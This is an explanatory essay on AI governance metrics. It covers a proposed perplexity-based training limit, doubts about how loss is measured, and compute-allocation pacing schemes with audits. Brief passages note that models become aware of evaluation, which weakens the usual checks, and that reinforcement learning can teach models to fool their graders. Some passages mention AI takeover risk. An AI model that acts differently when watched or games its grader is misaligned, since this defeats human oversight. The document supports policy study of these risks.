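Pachocki published his proposal on 22 November 2026. Kahn (2026) recounts in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that METR had just estimated that AI research at Anthropic was moving twice as fast as before, with a range from 30% faster to three times as fast, mostly because AI was doing more of the work. Two days before the proposal, news came that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Many researchers feared that AI would soon design its own successors faster than people could check them, and they wanted a way for the leading companies to slow down together.

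OpenAI had tracked its models' loss privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). From GPT-3.5 onward, it measured loss on code from its own codebase that it kept out of training. Pachocki, the chief scientist, acknowledged that publishing the results would show competitors where OpenAI stood.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main values on the curve. The last two columns of the table follow from the loss; the typical probability is a geometric average.

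| Point on the curve | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| First groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Window that Pachocki singles out | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50–51% |

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities in the window between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He bases this on the recent large gains in mathematics, which came at about 0.76. He also expects the usual methods of checking models to work less well over the same range, as models become more aware of when they are being trained or evaluated.

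He therefore proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or programs read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Further limits would follow, each with its own milestone.

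*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces the paragraph that sets this out, which includes no number for the first limit. The window marks where Pachocki expects new abilities, and a cautious industry might want to stop some way before it. OpenAI staff told early critics that this was not yet a specific proposal.

### A much steeper curve in 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) used losses that OpenAI had released for 13 models, all measured on the same text. They fitted two straight lines to the losses, with a break between them, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

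Going from 0.76 to the window takes four and a half to six months at the faster rate and about three years at the slower one.

The sevenfold figure depends on how one fits the trend, and METR later gave a range of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The fit estimates two slopes, a starting level and a break date from only about a dozen points. The earlier decline was also far from steady. GPT-4 was 0.08 below GPT-3.5, but GPT-4o, at about 0.904, was hardly any better than GPT-4.

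Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the curve as confirmation that pretraining still brings gains, but that does not mean the new rate will last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of saved-up research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms, and the date fits METR's break.

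If this is right, part of the steep fall is catch-up. The decline to 0.76 averages about 0.04 a year over the three and a half years since GPT-4, and at that pace the window is still one and a half to two years away. A regulator planning around the curve would want to know which rate to believe, but can't determine that from the figures OpenAI has published.

### Doubts about the measurement

OpenAI acknowledges that it had little unseen code to test on. Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, doubts this but thinks it possible.

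A small test set makes each loss measurement less precise, but much of the error should cancel out in comparisons between models because they are all tested on the same data. Leaked test data is more worrying. If the training data of recent models included copies or close variants of the test code, their loss would fall without any gain in general ability, and a few leaked files have a larger effect in a small test set.

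Mowshowitz's post also mentions that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change, made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, in how its models split text into tokens. If the new method produced 10% fewer tokens from the same code, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 1.01 instead of 0.91, because the same total is divided among fewer tokens. GPT-4o's 0.904 would correspond to 0.81 in the old tokens, a considerable improvement that the chart would not show. Correcting for this would make the curve less flat before 2026 and the break less sharp. It would not explain the fall during 2026, unless OpenAI changed the tokens again.

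### The same loss, very different ability

Kaplan answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept declining in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

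Pretraining loss doesn't measure capability gained from reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll, Kaplan wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning had brought big gains in capability with almost no change in loss. The Rupture Brief lists a loss of about 0.904 for both GPT-4o and o1, but scores of 127 and 142.5 on the capability index Kaplan used; the whole difference arose after pretraining.

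Ranking models by loss can also mislead. GPT-4.5 was larger than its contemporaries and, by Mowshowitz's reading of the chart, the one clear improvement in pretraining during the flat years. He found its loss similar to GPT-5.5's. Yet on Epoch AI's index, GPT-4.5 is 13 points behind GPT-5 and about 21 behind GPT-5.5.

Pachocki concedes in his post that long reasoning does not lower the loss. He argues that pretraining produces most of the surprising new abilities and that later stages mainly put them to use. The mathematics results partly support him, since they coincided with the much lower losses of 2026. But o1's developers gave it abilities that nobody could get out of GPT-4o at any reasonable price, and a limit on loss would have treated the two models the same.

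Pretraining loss and capability scores even began improving faster at different times. Epoch AI found that reasoning models made capability scores rise faster in 2024, while OpenAI's loss hardly moved. OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly in early 2026, but neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's rose faster at that time.

METR researchers offered a hypothesis to explain this in a note of 5 December, a format METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. They suggest that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use extra output tokens, and that capability tests reward both skills because they let models write at length. OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from better use of tokens at first and from better prediction later. If the hypothesis holds, loss measures only prediction, and a developer can improve either skill without improving the other.

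### Pushing developers towards reinforcement learning

A limit on loss would also change how developers train models. Kaplan warned that companies unable to improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, and that this "may be a more dangerous path".

Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting existing text, whereas reinforcement learning rewards results, so a model can learn to get them in ways its developer did not intend, such as fooling the program that grades its answers. A company that stopped pretraining at a loss of 0.72, say, could still spend ten times as much on reinforcement learning and end up with a more capable model that is also harder to supervise. The limit would not slow the company much, and it would shift work to the stage that worries many safety researchers most.

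The strength of this objection depends on how far reinforcement learning can go without better pretraining. If Ord is right that gains from reinforcement learning take more and more compute, a firm limit on loss would eventually hold back the whole process. But that could take several generations of models, and the limit is supposed to work before the next dangerous ability appears.

Developers could address this by agreeing to stop when a model passes either a certain loss or a certain capability score. The phrase "and other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal seems to allow this. Such a rule would have distinguished o1 from GPT-4o, but it would also bring back the weaknesses of capability tests.

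### Two hundred tokens or two hundred and fifty

Developers split text into tokens differently, so their losses are not on the same scale. Suppose two models predict the same passage of 1,000 characters:

- Developer A splits it into 200 tokens and has a loss of 1.0, for a total of 200 × 1.0 = 200.
- Developer B splits it into 250 tokens and has a loss of 0.8, for a total of 250 × 0.8 = 200.

Both models compress the passage to 200 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 289 bits, so they predict it equally well. However, a loss limit of 0.9 per token would stop B but not A.

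This is close to the real situation. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so Anthropic would look nearer to any shared limit than it is. If its models used 25% more tokens for the same code, OpenAI's window of 0.68 to 0.70 would correspond to 0.54 to 0.56 on Anthropic's scale.

The correction is easy. One divides the total loss by the number of characters, which does not depend on how anyone splits the text:

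loss per character = loss per token × tokens ÷ characters

Both developers in the example then get 0.2. OpenAI staff rightly said soon after the proposal appeared that the adjustment was not hard to make. It also removes an easy way to cheat, since a developer could otherwise raise its loss per token by switching to longer tokens.

Kaplan's objection about comparability extends beyond tokens, because each company measures loss on its own code. A tidy codebase full of standard patterns is easier to predict than an experimental one, regardless of how the code is split into tokens. *Rethinking Perplexity* (2026) finds that the result also varies with how much text the model reads at once. To make their results comparable, the companies would need to use the same test text and procedure, including how much of a program each model sees before making a prediction.

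A shared test set must consist of text that no participant has trained on, which rules out almost anything on the public internet. An independent body could commission new text and keep it secret, but it would have to run the test inside each company, because the companies don't hand over unreleased models. It would also have to replace the text from time to time and run some older models on both versions so that old and new scores stay comparable.

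A model's loss on a text depends on its training data, even if the model has never seen that text. Patel and Han compared their small models on benchmark questions instead of by loss on a fixed text, because the models had been trained on different data. A company that trains heavily on code will do better on a test made of code than an equally able company that trains on scientific papers. A mixture of code, science, ordinary prose and several languages would be fairer, though someone would have to choose the proportions.

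The choice also affects which danger the loss might track. Loss on code is probably somewhat related to hacking and automated AI research. It has little to do with a specialised model of viral proteins, which predicts amino acids instead of words, so a limit measured on code would leave out the biological models that governments already find hard to cover.

Companies could avoid comparisons with each other if each measured progress against its own earlier models. Mowshowitz thinks the path within one company's series of models matters most at first. This method would work for monitoring the speed of progress, but it is less fair as a stopping rule, since a company far behind would have to halt after the same fall in loss as the leader.

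### How easily a developer could cheat

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a developer could easily raise its loss while hardly harming the abilities it cares about. The logarithm shows how. Suppose a program takes a model's predictions, lowers every probability by a tenth and spreads the remainder evenly over all the tokens in its vocabulary. The right token's probability falls to about 0.9 of what it was, so the loss rises by

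−ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105

The reported figure for a model at 0.70 would be 0.805, well above the window, although the model still ranks every token in the same order. An inspector with full access to the model would notice the extra step, which the figure alone would not reveal.

Manheim replied that loss is harder to manipulate than most other measures, apart from deliberate sabotage on a known test. That seems fair for a company acting in good faith, which has a strong commercial reason to predict text as well as it can. Once a limit applies, though, the same company has a reason to report a higher loss, and the easiest way to do so doesn't make its model less capable. A developer who uses less compute to stay below a compute threshold at least ends up with a weaker model.

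Outside inspection therefore matters more for a loss limit than for most of the older metrics. According to The Rupture Brief, neither Pachocki's post nor a later essay by OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman included outside checks. In reply, Kaplan suggested placing independent evaluators inside the companies.

### Where the two companies agree

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than their exchange suggests. Pachocki accepts that loss should not be the only measurement. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He wrote that a complete system would have to make up for the drawbacks of loss, but he did not reject it. He also shares Pachocki's goal of keeping AI from improving itself without human oversight. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls loss a natural metric to track and limit in many possible agreements.

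Pachocki and Kaplan still differ on how much to rely on loss. Pachocki wants a key metric that developers can follow across companies, with loss as the leading candidate. Kaplan sees loss as one tool among several, and a poor guide to models whose ability comes mainly from reinforcement learning. The evidence from GPT-4o and o1 favors Kaplan's view. Loss does have an advantage over a count of operations, because it reflects gains in efficiency. That matters more now that Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

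Some critics reject the whole approach. Stein-Perlman argues that limiting trained models does too little as long as companies keep discovering better methods, because anyone who later ignores or abandons the limit can use all those methods at once. He would rather cap each company's compute or require a delay before it uses a new model. Manheim would first stop all training until rules exist.

The milestone may be harder to agree on than the metric. Developers can measure a loss of 0.70 precisely, but nobody has an equally clear measure of how well people understand and monitor a model. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that continuing is safe. If loss keeps falling at the rate METR measured, the companies have about half a year to agree on a test, a limit and a definition of adequate monitoring before their models enter the window.

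## Measuring the company instead of the model

A limit on loss or training compute applies to one model at a time, and a company that stays within it can keep improving its methods. Some proposals therefore measure the developer, by its revenue, its research spending or how it uses all its chips. Regulators then don't have to work out which operations belong to which model, but they learn less about what any particular model can do.

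### Revenue and research spending

California's SB 53 already uses such a measure, reserving its heavier duties for developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in revenue. Revenue is easy to check because companies already report it to investors and tax authorities. It is a good guide to which developers can afford the paperwork, but it doesn't reliably identify those doing advanced research. For example, a laboratory that raises $3 billion from investors and has nothing to sell would fall below the threshold.

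Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would use research spending instead. Their paper for the Carnegie Endowment includes a sample law covering anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The threshold counts only research aimed at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, which leaves out specialised biological models.

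They expect a spending test to need revising less often than a compute threshold. The companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, and legislators without technical training can follow a company's budget. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A spending test would have covered OpenAI whichever model it released next. When methods improve, a leading company tends to keep its budget and train something stronger, so its spending stays high even if its largest run shrinks.

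A fixed sum can still go out of date. If spending grows 3.5-fold a year, the rate Rahman uses, a developer that spends $80 million today would pass $1 billion in just over two years, whether or not it got any closer to the frontier.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also want the duties themselves to apply to the company, because some dangers don't come from any one model. A rival government might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the safety systems. A capable model that knows nothing about biological weapons could work with a weaker one that does know about them. Under their scheme, a company might regularly report new abilities in any of its systems, so nobody would have to decide when a modified model counts as new. They compare this to American finance, where regulators supervise many firms at the company level because the products change quickly, whereas drug regulators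 approve medicines one at a time.

According to Lawfare, the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, an industry body whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. It would still need a test for who counts as a frontier developer.

### Who falls below a spending test

A company could divide its research among subsidiaries so that none of them spends $1 billion. This is probably the easiest problem to solve. Banking and labour law already treat firms under common control as one firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think so few companies are at the frontier that an attempt to split one up would be obvious.

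Small, efficient developers are harder to cover with a spending test. If the cost of training a model to a given ability falls fourfold a year, an ability that first required a $70 million training run costs about $1 million three years later. A developer with that budget would fall far below the test's threshold, even if the ability was dangerous when a large company first reached it.

A government laboratory may have no revenue and a secret budget, and a foreign one has no reason to obey an American law. Publicly released models create another gap because the people who modify or use them spend very little. Each of GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits cost about a millionth of the amount in the sample law.

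Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer for that case. They argue that the leading companies would need special rules anyway, because new kinds of risk are likely to appear there first. That is a sound reason to watch those companies, but it means that spending only shows which developers are ahead, and a developer far behind the leaders can still have a dangerous model.

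### Logging what the chips do

Other proposals would measure how a company uses its compute. In late July 2026, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for tools to "pace", or control the speed of, automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded by proposing minimum shares of compute for certain uses. A company might have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for everything else.

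Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, then argued that nearly every plan for slowing AI down needs audited records of compute use. Whatever a rule forbids, a company could do it on chips that nobody is monitoring. A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how to keep the records. Like Lifland, they write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Their procedure has four steps:

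1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the type of chip and who ran it. Depending on the job, the log also records the model, the data and whether the results feed into training.
2. It converts the chip-hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. AI systems and people then sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't.
3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error.
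4. An outside auditor checks the report.

They illustrate the result with two invented companies, one working at full speed and one that has moved compute away from research.

| Use of compute | Full speed | Slowed |
|---|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that later feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Programs that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
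| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows together make up the capabilities share, which falls from 66% to 20%.

### A cap of 15%

In a blog post of the same title a day later, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimated that a 15% cap on this share from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration in progress once AI does the research on AI) by about a year. They call the figure rough and are not very confident in any detail of the plan. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

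A simple calculation gives a delay of similar size. Going from 66% to 15% cuts research compute 4.4-fold. Total AI computing capacity has recently grown about 2.6-fold a year, and a company growing at that rate would need

ln 4.4 ÷ ln 2.6 ≈ 1.55 years

to get back to the research compute it had before the cap. Progress would slip by less than that if researchers found ways to manage with fewer experiments, and by more if the lost progress would itself have sped up later research.

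Once the company has cut research to 15% of its compute, its research compute grows as fast as before, because a fixed share grows at the same rate as the total. The cap is also lenient towards the largest companies. One with a million H100s could use 150,000 of them for research, while an uncapped company with 200,000 H100s that used 66% would have 132,000. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, avoids this with a hard cap on total research compute and a progressive tax below it. A hard cap would hold back the largest companies most, but officials would have to choose a number and keep it up to date, as they did with MTOPS.

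### How far off an audit could be

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic procedure could verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They estimate that with additional auditing measures, the error would be about 6% even under that pressure. If this means 6% of the company's total compute, a company that reports using 15% for capabilities under a 15% cap might really be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows. The same error would matter much less at 66%. An audit this accurate can therefore show that a company has slowed down a lot, but it is less useful for enforcing an exact limit.

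One of their checks is to publish descriptions of about 30 projects that the company has classed as not improving capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. Suppose 5% of that compute really goes to capabilities research. The chance that the sample includes some of it is

1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 79%

and over two reports it rises to about 95%. Someone still has to recognise the research from the company's own description of it. Dean and Larsen want the reports to appear at first in the safety plan that SB 53 requires, and later in financial filings, where a false statement carries real liability.

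Auditors also have to be sure they have seen all the chips. Lifland points out that a company could do its research with another company's publicly available model, so that the work never appears in its own logs. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is fairly optimistic and lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders can verify now or soon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites programs that identify AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested these programs on customers who try to disguise their work. Auditors also have a harder task than identifying training, because they need to distinguish safety experiments from capabilities experiments, and the two can put much the same load on a chip.

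Converting to a common unit brings back the problem of rating different chips. A company might serve customers on 1,000 H100s and use 1,000 H20s to generate attempts for reinforcement learning. By TPP, an H20 is worth 0.15 of an H100, so research takes up 13% of the company's compute and the company meets the cap. By memory bandwidth, an H20 is worth 1.19 H100s, and research takes up 54%. The higher figure is more accurate if memory bandwidth limits the work. Dean and Larsen would require companies to publish their conversion ratios so that outsiders could at least redo the calculation.

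### What counts as capabilities research

Dean and Larsen count any compute that helps capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety. That includes experiments on methods and data, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and the company's own use of AI for any of these. They admit that the definition is imprecise and has many edge cases. Training models on human feedback, for example, grew largely out of safety research and then made chatbots good enough to sell.

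In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) begin with the requirements for a definition. Limiting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially, even when companies rename or rearrange their work to escape it. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on how to classify a given job.

Counting everything an AI company does would meet these requirements. Westover and Sheffield want something narrower because it would let companies put their remaining compute into safety, and because outside access to models spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. They exempt narrow safety work and narrow product development, but would drop either exemption if judging what qualifies proved too hard. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than leave real capabilities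 research uncounted.

They also treat jobs that use very little compute as negligible, which makes the rule practical but could leave some innovative research uncounted. Barnett estimates that eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the innovations he studied, and eight chips are less than 0.001% of the total in a company with a million. The company would still need much larger experiments to find out which ideas work at scale, and the rule would count those.

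Lifland and colleagues had tried to avoid the problem of defining safety research in August. Under their plan, compute would count as safety research if the company published all the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company has little reason to give its rivals a valuable method, so it would tend to keep capabilities research out of that category. The drawback is that any useful capabilities method published under the plan would be available to everyone.

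Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice and that the idea is much easier to support than any mechanism for it. He still expects governments to try it, and worries that they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one.

### Does hardware become a useful metric again?

A company's total compute includes work that training thresholds miss. When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI, so counting one run captured most of the compute behind the model. Developers now also use a lot of compute on teacher models, synthetic data and experiments. A full log of the company's chips includes all of this, whichever model the law assigns it to. It also covers a run spread over several data centres, provided the auditors know about every site.

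A company's research compute may indicate how fast its models are improving, whereas regulators use the compute behind one run to judge how capable one model is. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that more compute lets a country run more AI researchers and more experiments in parallel. Parrack puts the American compute advantage over China at about nine to one, and expects it to speed up research increasingly as AI improves. This view fits Kaplan's emphasis on compute for research at a company whose own training runs mostly stay below 10^26 operations.

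Efficiency gains weaken this metric too, because they make experiments cheaper. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, the same chips can run three times as many experiments of the old kind. But researchers may need larger experiments as the easy discoveries run out. Dividing the efficiency gain by Barnett's 2.5-fold yearly growth in compute per innovation gives the yearly growth in useful experiments on a fixed number of chips:

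- 3 ÷ 2.5 = 1.2, if the compute needed falls threefold
- 6 ÷ 2.5 = 2.4, if it falls sixfold

To hold the number of experiments steady, a regulator would have to lower an absolute cap on research compute by 17 to 58% a year. A threshold on single models would have to fall by 67 to 83% a year to keep tracking the same level of capability. On these figures, the cap on research compute goes out of date more slowly, but this advantage depends on Barnett's growth rate. Researchers might have used more compute only because they had more, and if they didn't need it, the advantage disappears.

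Progress can also come long after the compute that produced it was used. If OpenAI did apply two years of saved-up research at once in early 2026, its research compute in those months was a poor indicator of how fast its models were improving. Lifland calls a stock of unused methods like this a "software overhang" and warns that limiting only training runs would create one. The methods could produce a sudden jump when training resumed, or leak to rivals in the meantime. This is partly why he prefers to limit research compute, which slows both the discovery and the use of new methods.

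### How much AI speeds up AI research

Research also takes labour, and AI now does a growing share of it. If AI lets a company get twice as much research out of the same chips, a count of chip-hours won't show the change. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, a forum post from 2024, therefore describes an AI system by how many times faster it makes the labour of AI research.

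Overall progress speeds up by less, because researchers have to wait for experiments and because some progress comes simply from using more compute. For an AI that triples research labour, the post's rough calculation is

overall speed = 0.4 × (1 + 2 × (1 − share of the gain lost to scarce compute)) + 0.6

where 0.4 is the assumed share of progress that comes from better software. If scarce compute takes away a quarter of the gain, progress is 1.6 times as fast. The figure is 1.8 if compute is no obstacle and 1.4 if it takes away half. The result also depends on the 0.4. With the share implied by *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a little over half, the central figure rises from 1.6 to about 1.8.

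The effect of any cap on research compute depends on the scarcity term. If experiments are the main bottleneck, cutting compute slows a company greatly, and its research compute is a good measure of its pace. If skilled labour can largely make up for missing experiments, a company with better AI researchers could stay under the cap and still move quickly.

IFP proposes using automation itself as the trigger. Governments would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that exceeded a threshold would have an incentive to move compute and staff to other work, such as running existing models and developing new applications. Automation is closer to the feared event than a chip count is, but it is much harder to measure because someone has to estimate how fast the research would have gone without AI. The range of METR's estimate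 for Anthropic was too wide to tell whether the company had crossed a threshold set at a doubling of research speed.

AI systems that do research are easier to track than human researchers because they run on chips. Dean and Larsen's plan counts the compute a company uses to run them towards its capabilities share, so the cap limits their labour as well as the experiments. As AI takes over more of the work, research compute should include more of what drives progress. But running a model of a given ability gets 5 to 10 times cheaper every year, on Epoch AI's rough estimate, so the same capped compute would support a steadily larger or more capable AI workforce.

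A delay on new models would address this more directly. Lifland and colleagues suggested that companies do AI research using only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, would also rather block the internal use of new models than move compute. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, the forum users elifland and romeo (2026) judge a compute cap about as good as a delay or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. The cap slows research immediately, while the delay has more effect in the long run. A delay would still require compute audits, because auditors would have to check that no chip anywhere in the company was running a newer model for research.
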